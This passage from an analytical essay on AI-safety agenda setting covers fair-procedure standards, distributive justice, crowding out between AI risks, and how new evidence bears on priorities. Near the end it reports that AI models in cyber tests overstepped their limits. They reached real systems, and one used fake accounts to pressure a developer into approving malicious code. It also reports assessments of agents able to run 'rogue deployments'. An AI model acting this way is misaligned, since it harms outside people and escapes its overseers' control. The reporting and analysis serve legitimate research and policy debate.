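Health services have argued about priorities for decades because they can't pay for every treatment. Daniels (2000) recounts in *Accountability for reasonableness* that some countries first set up national commissions to state the principles for rationing. The principles were too general to decide real cases, and reasonable people disagreed about how much priority to give the worst off and how readily to add up small benefits to many people. Daniels concludes that people who can't agree on principles may still be able to agree on a fair way of deciding.

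Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an update on the framework of that name, set out four conditions for such a process:

- **Publicity:** decision makers are fully open about the grounds for each decision.
- **Relevance:** they rely on reasons that the people with a stake in the decision can agree are relevant.
- **Revisability:** they can change a decision in light of new evidence and arguments.
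- **Enforcement:** someone makes sure that they meet the other three conditions.

Justice still limits the result, so following the steps doesn't entitle a body to discriminate against a group of patients. The British National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the Mexican government and the World Health Organization have all used the framework as a guide. Researchers have also tried it in much poorer settings, including a Ugandan hospital in *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* reviewed 16 evaluations of how health bodies set priorities and found that 12 used the framework. Eleven of the 16 judged only the process, two only the consequences, and three both.

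The publicity condition explains what went wrong when the coalition's director kept quiet about the grant. Fear of losing the grant wasn't necessarily a bad reason. If she had told the members that the coalition would lose two-thirds of its budget, they might have agreed that this was relevant, since the coalition couldn't study anything if it closed. By saying nothing, she denied them the chance to reject the bargain or look for another funder.

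Badano thinks that the relevance condition admits too many considerations. Besides cost-effectiveness, NICE may consider the severity of a disease, the potential for innovation, benefits at the end of life, disadvantaged groups and the special claims of children. The framework doesn't specify how to weigh these against each other, so the decision makers fall back on intuition. They can't fully explain their intuitions, which can let custom and vested interests settle the matter undetected. This objection is damaging for a theory of capture, because a coalition that lists scale, urgency, fairness and feasibility as its reasons could defend a 60/20/20 or a 20/40/40 split equally well, and a partner that swayed the choice might leave no trace.

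Daniels, in *Just health*, responds to the philosopher Annette Rid, who also worried that the relevance condition was unclear and added little. He does not expect the process to produce a consensus on reasons, so a vote may be necessary. But he and Sabin don't want to rely on votes alone, because deliberation directs people toward reasons that even the losers can agree are relevant. This doesn't fully answer Badano, since members who depend on the partner's money could still vote for its plan after an orderly discussion. But the discussion leaves a record of what they said, which a critic can compare with what the partner wanted. *The ethical canary* adds that people can reasonably disagree about what makes a procedure fair, just as they do about principles, so the framework shifts some of the disagreement to the procedure instead of ending it.

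Another critic, the philosopher Dan Hausman, argues that fair procedure matters only when it leads to fairer results or when principles of fairness leave the choice open. Voorhoeve, Dale and Gopinathan disagree in *Response to Critics of Open and Inclusive*, which defends a 2023 World Bank report on health financing that they wrote with four others. In 2017, Ukraine's elected parliament passed a reform law that created a tax-funded package of care for everyone, and many experts thought the law fair. But the reformers were in a hurry, and they left out associations of health professionals because they considered them too invested in a corrupt system. Strong resistance followed. Yuriy Dzhygyr, a lead adviser on the reform, later said that the real choice had been between solidarity and a personal link between contributions and care, and that the reformers should have told the public so.

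Thailand took longer to decide an easier question. Its criteria clearly favoured paying for a drug that prevents HIV infection in people at high risk, but officials still gathered evidence and heard from patient groups and other organizations. People surveyed in a case study thought this contributed to public trust. The two cases make it plausible that a body with a good agenda can still owe people a hearing, but they can't establish how much difference procedure makes, and the link between haste and resistance in Ukraine rests on the judgment of several experts.

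The World Bank report adds the principle of consistency over time, which bears directly on capture. Voorhoeve and colleagues interpret it to mean that a body should not change its decision-making process ad hoc or under pressure from special interests. In the coalition's first history, the partner changed who wrote the draft before it changed the draft's contents. A critic who looked only at the coalition's topics would miss the change in who wrote the draft.

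Even a well-designed hearing can be lopsided. Daniels cites a study of committees that decided on new medical technologies, in which the cardiac committee's single lay member was less effective than the cancer committee's three. A single seat for people from poorer countries in an AI coalition is likewise unlikely to achieve much.

### Asking who bears the harm and who was absent

The standard of distributive justice concerns who gains from an agenda, who bears the harms it does not address, and who had no part in setting it. Advocates of development and access often start from urgent need. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu said in 2025 that Africa should not even talk about AI while people there lack ordinary electricity. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, describe a more careful version of this argument, in which African governments are setting priorities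 rationally. On this view, a state that is short of clinics and schools has little capacity to spare for risks that seem uncertain or distant, so it treats AI safety as a luxury that can wait.

Iluobe and Selvan think this explanation has some merit but is incomplete. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already present in Africa, so a government that waits is postponing a problem it already has. They also cite research showing that large technology firms influence which issues governments prioritize. Neglect of safety may therefore come partly from outside influence and from incentives that favour adoption. A shift toward access can serve companies that want new customers as well as people who need the technology.

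Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African states and the African Union, along with strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the Union. They rated the emphasis on development as high in all of the strategies and the attention to safety as low in six of the 13 national ones. When governments discussed risk, they concentrated on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and said little about concentrated power or increasingly capable AI systems. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments of what governments say, which may differ from what governments do.

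The second half of the complaint is that Africa is absent from the places where others make the rules. According to Iluobe and Selvan, only one African country takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes, and safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions. They conclude that African governments should engage more with long-term risks, including the possibility that advanced systems pursue goals contrary to human welfare, because otherwise people elsewhere will write the safeguards. So an argument from Africa's exclusion does not automatically favour access over catastrophic risk. They also call the trade-off between innovation and safety largely artificial. That may be true for a government choosing how to regulate, but a coalition with ten staff does face a trade-off, because a person who works on access is not working on loss of control.

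*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) also treats safety as an African concern. Many of its 25 co-authors work at African universities and research institutes. Iluobe and Selvan cite its example of Kenya's 2022 elections, when altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions. Canada's International Development Research Centre and a British development programme funded the paper. Critics who distrust Western funding for work on catastrophic risk should question this funding too, although it does not make the paper captured.

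Representation is a problem for this standard. African presidents are not the citizens whom faulty software harms, and a leader who wants investment may have little interest in limiting surveillance. A donor who fears a catastrophe will point out that future generations are absent from every meeting. An advocate of distributive justice can agree that future people count and still insist on asking living people what they want, since only the living can be asked. But a catastrophe would kill poor people too, so the advocate must also count how preventing it would benefit them.

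### The coalition under all five standards

The five standards can be applied to the coalition's move from 60/20/20 to 20/40/40, where the first number is the share for catastrophic risk. Suppose the coalition's founding document lists the three areas without ranking them.

| Standard | If the partner's money caused the shift | If argument persuaded the members |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Permitted | Permitted |
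| Expected value | Right if others already cover most of the work that the four staff gave up | Same verdict |
| Democratic authorization | No electorate was involved, and the members had no vote on the change | No electorate was involved, but the members voted |
| Fair procedure | Wrong, because the director hid a reason and nobody could contest it | Mostly right, though outsiders had no appeal |
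| Distributive justice | Probably a fairer split, but the people affected were absent | Same verdict |

Three of the rows are the same for both histories. The founding document permits either split, and moving four people has the same effects whatever the reason. If better-funded groups cover most of their old work, the expected-value standard supports the shift even when the partner bought it. That might change if nobody else would do the dropped study of loss of control. The more honest history does no better than the other on distributive justice. The members heard from the partner's researchers about people who had lost welfare payments, but nobody invited the people themselves.

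Only procedure and authorization separate the two histories, and authorization does so only if a members' vote can stand in for an election. A critic who wants to detect bought agendas therefore needs a standard based on how people made the decision, because someone who judges by results may accept a bought agenda that turned out well.

The choice of standard matters more when the shift runs the other way, with a donor who fears a catastrophe moving the coalition from 20/40/40 to 60/20/20. Someone who uses expected value and thinks a catastrophe fairly likely will tend to clear this donor and blame the partner in the original case. Someone who uses distributive justice and gives most weight to people suffering now will tend to do the opposite. Both are applying their standards consistently, but each will look biased to the other. The direction of the shift makes no difference under fair procedure,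 which is a strong reason to prefer that standard when these two groups accuse each other.

All five standards can support a finding of capture, but only in a fairly crude case. Suppose the partner sells the faulty welfare software and threatens to withdraw its grant unless the four researchers promote the product in poor countries whose parliaments have voted to stop using it. The coalition's founding document forbids promoting products, and the director hides the arrangement from the members. The work would breach the mandate, do harm, defy elected legislatures, be done for a secret reason and hurt poor people who had no say. Hardly anyone would defend it, whereas in actual disputes about AI agendas, each side wants something that at least one standard supports.

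It makes sense to match the standard to the body that sets the agenda. If critics had to show that a change failed all five standards, they could prove almost nothing, and if failing any one were enough, they could condemn nearly every change. A public institute with a statute should answer to the statute, and one without should answer to an elected government that gives its reasons in public. A coalition or an international summit has no electorate of its own, so fair procedure is the best standard for it. A donor that claims to maximize expected value should have to defend its grants on that basis. It is less clear whether donors also owe the people they affect an equal say. Voorhoeve and colleagues discuss critics who applied the World Bank report's principle of equality to foreign donors' decisions in the American AIDS relief programme, and think this step needs further justification.

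Applying the standard of fair procedure to the coalition still leaves Engstrom's counterfactual question of what the members would have chosen after an open discussion. The director was wrong to stay silent, whatever the members would have thought. But if they would have voted for the same split, the partner's pressure did not change the outcome, and the coalition was badly run rather than captured. To show capture, the critic has to make it plausible that the members, knowing all the reasons, would have kept more people on catastrophic risk.

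## Does attention to one AI risk take attention from another?

The coalition has ten posts, so it can put more people on present harms or access only by taking them off catastrophic risk. Critics on both sides often assume that AI governance as a whole has the same problem, known as crowding out, in which one concern loses attention, money or staff because another gained them. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI systems, said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. Critics of the later AI summits make the opposite complaint, that investment and access pushed catastrophic risk aside.

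The assumption that attention to one AI risk takes attention from another is more plausible for some kinds of attention than for others. For example, it is more plausible for a committee's hearing time than for a person's concern, because a person can worry about two risks at once more easily than a committee can hold two hearings at once.

### Public concern

The best evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part only once. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

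Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the groups' reactions.

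Participants in the first experiment then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question mixed two judgments, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third experiment. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted *p*-value indicates how easily chance alone could produce such an effect, allowing for the number of tests, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

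| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
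| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. The last seven effects should be negative if the headlines also distracted people from immediate risks. Six are positive, though only one of those is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

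The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles make people forget about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, since each participant read five headlines once. They also tested only whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, not whether talk of present harms makes people less worried about catastrophe.

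The main results also rest on ratings, which let a participant give two risks nine out of ten each. Problems do compete in Gallup's long-running poll question, which asks people to name the most important problem facing the United States. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) used it in *The Politics of Attention* to trace American priorities since the Second World War. Nearly three-quarters of answers named the economy in 1982, while poverty never got above 12%. They concluded that war and the economy generally crowd out narrower issues such as welfare and the environment. People who name the economy may still care about poverty as much as before, but a politician who reads the poll will see that few voters put poverty first.

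A similar question arises in research on climate change, where some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new threat reduces concern about an old one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about the climate. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, reports some evidence that online discussion of climate change and attention to climate news fell during the pandemic. The evidence on worry itself is mixed, but people may still care about a problem while talking and reading about it less.

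Some campaigners hope to use concern about one AI risk to get action on another. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children mobilized them most, and messages about existential risk mobilized them least in every demographic group. The researchers, who work for organizations that want more public pressure on AI policy, recommend campaigning on everyday harms to create demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. Their test does not show whether concern about everyday harms would carry over to catastrophic risk.

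### News and policy debate

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against simple distraction in individuals. It adds that the result does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

The first evidence on those questions dates from 2023. Interest in existential risk from AI jumped that spring, after the release of GPT-4 and a statement on extinction risk signed by leading researchers and company heads. Google searches for the best-known critics and organizations working on present harms mostly held steady or rose afterwards, and some critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League its largest grant yet that August. In October, President Biden's executive order on AI covered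 bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models.

None of these indicators is strong. A simple statistical model of the search data linked a rise in interest in existential risk to more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer about copyright, with most other effects indistinguishable from zero. But the model controlled only for general interest in AI, so other events could have affected both kinds of search. Follower counts don't show whom officials listen to, and foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a shift in their priorities might not have been visible yet. The Bletchley summit in November 2023 gave some support to the view that existential risk draws attention away from present harms, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The organizers said they chose this focus because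 existing national and international processes were better places to deal with present harms.

Later studies of news coverage also do not show present harms losing attention. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish press after the release of ChatGPT, found that articles about short-term risks increased more than articles about long-term ones. Most of the articles had no core argument about risk. However, national totals can hide large differences between outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that American coverage of discrimination and of misuse varied with an outlet's politics. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, while some right-leaning coverage focused on AI that could destroy humanity. Such stories may hardly compete for attention, because they appear in different outlets with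 different readers.

*Regulating AI* (2026) found that 61% of reports by US state legislative committees discussed discrimination and toxic content, while none discussed AI pursuing its own goals. These reports don't support the claim that catastrophic risk has taken over AI policy. Nor do they show that discrimination pushed loss of control off the agenda, since that would require evidence that earlier reports covered loss of control.

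National parliaments offer a way to follow changes over time. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments. Between 2023 and the first four months of 2026, the share of AI speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. All other AI topics together therefore fell from 82.0% to 66.2% of the AI debate, which looks like crowding out. But the debate itself grew, from 1.06% to 1.70% of all speeches. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all parliamentary speech that went to AI topics other than work:

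2023: 1.06% × 82.0% ≈ 0.87%

2026: 1.70% × 66.2% ≈ 1.13%

The other AI topics lost share within the AI debate but gained about 30% in parliament as a whole. Any time AI took came mostly from subjects unrelated to AI. These figures are rough because Chueri and Törnberg used a deliberately broad keyword search to find AI speeches. They also don't separate catastrophic risk from the other topics, so attention to it could have shrunk while the rest grew.

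### How institutions ration attention

Jones and Baumgartner explain why displacement is more likely inside institutions. A government can work on thousands of issues at once by dividing them among agencies and committees, but a president or a full legislature can take up only a few, so issues have to pass through what they call a "bottleneck of attention". A warning that would lead to action in a quiet year may not do so when many other issues are competing for attention. When a new issue gets through, it pushes others aside, often without anyone deciding that they matter less. A war or a banking crisis could therefore displace an AI topic with no stronger partner involved.

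But even a legislature's agenda can change in size. Jones and Baumgartner found that the total capacity of the American agenda rose and fell after the Second World War, shrinking as conservatives argued that government had grown too large.

Their history of crime policy shows how far public concern, legislative attention and money can diverge. All three rose together in the late 1960s. Public concern and newspaper coverage dropped after the mid-1970s, but congressional hearings kept increasing with the crime rate until about 1990. Spending kept rising through the 1990s, even as crime fell, because agencies and programmes were already in place and professional groups defended them. Opinion polls alone would have been a very poor guide to the budget. For the same reason, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show whether an AI institute has cut its work on bias.

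Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government*, measured crowding out more directly. They sorted about 50,000 statements from annual government speeches in six countries into 19 topics, and calculated how widely each speech spread its attention with a measure called entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the speech on topic *i*. *H* is zero if one topic fills the speech and about 2.94 if all 19 get equal shares. Speeches became less diverse when governments said more about the economy, defence, international affairs or the running of government. Devoting half of a speech to international affairs lowered *H* by about 0.52. Jennings and colleagues concluded that these core topics displace others, such as health, education and the environment, but not one another.

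Some crowding out is inevitable in this data because the shares of a speech always add up to 100%. The more useful finding is that governments discussed subjects such as civil rights and science and technology more when the core topics received less attention. If AI follows the same pattern, a minister who presents it as a matter of defence may give it a safer place on the agenda than one who presents it as a matter of discrimination. Concerns about discrimination would then be at a disadvantage, even if nobody set out to push them aside.

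Conflict over one issue can also increase debate on related ones. In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, Lewallen (2024) explains that committees handle many issues at once, but Congress must make final decisions on them one at a time. Lewallen found that when an issue caused more disagreement at the decision stage, committee members also attached more separate views to their reports on it. The effect was short-lived, and it was clearest in three areas, including science and technology. A fight in Congress over AI catastrophe might therefore make committees argue more about AI in general.

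In September 2026, Congress reacted to warnings by Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Dozens of lawmakers from both parties were soon promoting proposals to regulate AI models after years of limited action, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026). On 30 September, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo testified about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, to the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, according to his post *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. The hearing took time that senators could have spent on another subject, but not necessarily on another AI risk such as algorithmic bias, since this subcommittee might well have spent it on the census.

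Congress could also expand its capacity to consider AI risks. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress proposes a new committee to deal with the danger of AI that automates AI research. The committee would hold hearings on the subject without using an existing committee's hearing time, though its members would still have to find time for them.

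### When concerns compete and when they help each other

Economists call two goods substitutes if people who get more of one want less of the other, and complements if more of one makes the other more useful. Two AI concerns can be both. A law that makes companies report serious incidents could help regulators find both discriminatory software and dangerous loss of control, so people campaigning on either problem have reason to support it. Once the law passes, the two concerns compete for investigators' time, because the regulator has to decide which reports they read first.

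*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for dealing with short- and long-term risks together, partly because decisions about a technology now can limit people's options later. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, used to think talk of existential risk was a distraction but has since said he was wrong. He thinks the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since Biden's executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's judgment, but it is somewhat more credible because it goes against his earlier view.

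Shared benefits are most likely when the main obstacle is getting anyone to act on AI at all, and less likely once there is a budget to divide. A post for a specialist in biological weapons can't also go to a specialist in welfare software, and a summit afternoon spent on investment can't also be spent on loss of control. Some work helps with more than one risk, such as methods for testing whether a model follows instructions, so even when the number of posts is fixed, attention to one risk doesn't necessarily take attention from another.

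*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps that can be checked separately. Suppose a critic claims that talk of existential risk brings technology executives into policymaking, who then draw attention away from present harms. The critic has to show that the executives have become prominent, that talk of existential risk is the reason, and that their involvement reduces work on present harms. Evidence that executives have become prominent is easy to find, but it does little to establish the other two steps.

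### Which charges need evidence of a fixed budget

The coalition could change its shares without taking anyone off anything. Suppose it has two people on catastrophic risk and four on each of the other areas, and a donor pays for five new posts on catastrophic risk. The share of staff on catastrophic risk rises from 20% to 47%, and the share on present harms falls from 40% to 27%. But the same four people still work on present harms. The arithmetic in posts is:

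change in present harms = change in total − change in catastrophic risk − change in access

0 = 5 − 5 − 0

When the total is fixed, the first term on the right is zero, and any gain for one area must come from another. This happened in the coalition's original shift, where catastrophic risk lost four posts because the other areas gained two each. A critic of an institute with a set headcount, or of a summit with a set number of sessions, can therefore establish displacement from a staff list or a timetable. The critic should still check which topic lost out, since the posts or sessions may have come from one unrelated to AI risk.

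Because the totals for philanthropy, the press and "AI policy" as a whole can grow, a falling share is not enough to support a charge about them. The critic needs direct evidence of a limit, such as a foundation that closed one programme to pay for another, or a bill that lost its hearing to a rival. Growth in the total doesn't disprove the charge either. If the coalition's donor had been ready to pay for five posts on present harms until a lobbyist changed its mind, work on present harms lost those five posts. An email or a draft budget could show this, since the final staff numbers would not include posts that were never funded.

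Without such evidence, a critic could still object that the donor had turned the coalition into mainly a catastrophic-risk group. That objection to its direction might be fair, but just as many researchers as before would be working to help people who lost their benefits because of faulty welfare software.

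## When does new evidence about risk justify new priorities?

In one of the coalition's two histories, the members changed its priorities because they had learned something. Any body that changes direction can say the evidence has changed, and the claim sounds equally convincing whether or not it is true. An outsider has to know what kind of change in the evidence the body means before checking the claim.

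### Four reasons to change course

A body may revise its estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. It may find that work on a problem achieves more or less than it expected, which is a change in tractability. Other groups may take up the problem or abandon it, which changes how neglected it is. Or the body's values may change, so that it gives more weight to one kind of harm or one group of people without changing its beliefs about the facts.

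An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, in whatever units the coalition uses to measure harm, and has a 2% chance of happening. One researcher working for a year lowers that chance by 1% of its value, from 2% to 1.98%. The expected gain from the year's work is:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.2

Suppose a year's work on present harms gains 0.1 and a year's work on catastrophic risk gains more, so catastrophic risk comes first. If new evidence then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 0.5%, the work on catastrophic risk gains only 0.05, and present harms should come first. The priorities switch when the chance of catastrophe falls below 1%.

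Now suppose the probability is back at 2%, but the members decide they have given too little weight to people whom AI is already hurting. They multiply the value of work on present harms by 2.5. That work now counts for 0.25 against 0.2, so the order flips again, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Tractability and neglectedness affect how much one researcher can lower the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose 100 researchers already work on catastrophic risk, so adding one enlarges the field by 1%. Suppose also that enlarging the field by 1% lowers the probability by 1% of its current value. The table varies one factor at a time.

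| What changes | Gain from a year on catastrophic risk | Gain from a year on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability: falls from 2% to 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Tractability: a 1% larger field lowers the probability by only 0.4% of its value | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Neglectedness: the field grows from 100 to 300 researchers | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Values: present harms count 2.5 times as much | 0.20 | 0.25 |

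All four changes put present harms first, but they need different support. A claim about probability needs test results, incidents or forecasts, while a claim about tractability needs a record of what earlier work achieved. A claim about neglectedness is often the easiest to check, since it mostly depends on which organizations employ people to work on which problems. The justification for a change of values depends on whether the people who made the change had the authority to do so, not on any study of AI systems.

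The size of a risk and the number of people already working on it can also favor opposite priorities. Suppose the chance of catastrophe doubles to 4%, and other groups respond by expanding the field fivefold. One more researcher now enlarges the field by only 0.2%, so a year's work gains 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.002 = 0.08. The coalition would do more good by moving to present harms. Evidence that catastrophic risk has grown therefore does not by itself show that the coalition was wrong to stop working on it. However, every group might reason this way at once and leave.

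The period the 2% applies to also matters. If a safety test takes two years to develop, the coalition should care about the risk during the years when people will use it, so evidence that current AI systems are harmless is a weak reason to stop preparing for future ones.

### Evidence on catastrophic risk

In 2023 the case for taking catastrophic risk seriously rested mostly on arguments and forecasts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing advanced models that November and had tested more than 30 by the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* two years later. According to the full *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete about half of beginner-level professional cybersecurity tasks, up from roughly one in ten at the start of that period.

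The institute's testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. But they needed several hours to find a general method for getting one model to help with biological misuse, compared with minutes for another released six months earlier. So the same tests gave reasons to think both that AI was becoming more dangerous and that work on safeguards was helping. Both conclusions would favour more of that work, unless enough other people were already doing it.

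The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, had more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than a test showing that the models would help, but in 2023 few people thought models were close enough to this ability for the question to be difficult. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy points out that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. An institute can cite it for the facts, but would need a further argument to justify a budget based on them.

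In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. A company may gain from describing its product as dangerously powerful, so the claim needed an outside check. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. US policy changed direction after the episode.

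METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested a model called Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Someone who had expected progress to stall should have changed their mind, but anyone already planning for steady improvement learned much less and so had less reason to change their agenda.

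Other evidence from 2026 concerned how models behave. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

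Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. These incidents make it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction. They don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the tests asked the models to hack and ran without the safeguards that released models have.

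Overall estimates of the danger rose less sharply. METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that two of Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage, partly because one of them, Opus 4, had limited capabilities. In early 2026 METR examined whether AI agents used internally by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make the deployment hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

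That August, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent blog post about the company's report. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

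The reason for a low risk rating matters more for an agenda than the rating itself. If the risk were low because alignment training worked, a coalition might reasonably move staff elsewhere. If it is low because models can't yet do enough damage, it will probably rise as they improve, and work on safeguards should start before then. A minister who accurately quoted the rating but left out the reason could draw the wrong conclusion.

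By November METR was less comfortable about AI's role in AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The evidence from these three years makes catastrophic risk more credible than it was in 2023. But none of it quantifies the probability of a catastrophe, so the coalition can't use it to choose between 2% and 0.5%.

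### Evidence on present harms and slower effects

Evidence that AI is already harming people also grew. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the International AI Safety Report covers dangers from deepfakes to the job market. On jobs, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes early signs that total employment may not fall but demand for entry-level workers in creative professions is declining. Researchers disagree about how far such changes will go.

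There is also early evidence that relying on AI tools weakens critical thinking and encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. In one study the report cites, doctors who had become used to AI assistance during colonoscopies later worked without it. The rate at which they found precancerous growths was about six percentage points lower than before they started using AI. This is a measured effect on medical care, though other changes at the clinics could have contributed to it.

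The report also contains evidence for prioritising wider access to AI. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. That gap does not show that spending money on wider access would do more good than spending it on electricity or clinics.

These findings concern past events, so they are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. But they don't provide a single measure of harm, and evidence of a new harm doesn't show whether a coalition of ten could do anything about it. In practice, the example's figure of 0.1 for a year's work on present harms is as hard to estimate as the 2%.

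The most developed argument for paying attention to slower effects comes from researchers who also expect rapid technical progress. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how quickly people and organizations change will limit its effects more than how quickly the technology advances.

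Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. Even if AI finds promising drugs much faster, clinical trials still take years, so someone who wants the benefits has to work on how regulators and companies test drugs. They favour a broad portfolio of defences against risk, with alignment as only one part, and call society's resilience the most neglected. Of the four reasons, this argument mainly concerns neglectedness and tractability. A coalition could accept it and still think a catastrophe fairly likely.

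Kapoor and colleagues also disagree with many forecasters about AI automating AI research. They think most tests of this ability use tasks with easily verified results, and that AI performs much worse on open-ended work. In their first open-ended trial, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents.

The rejected papers are relevant evidence, but mostly about whether AI can replace researchers. AI could speed up research a great deal while humans still choose the problems. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in an earlier risk assessment. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. So the rejected papers are a poor reason to assume that progress will be slow.

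### The direction test

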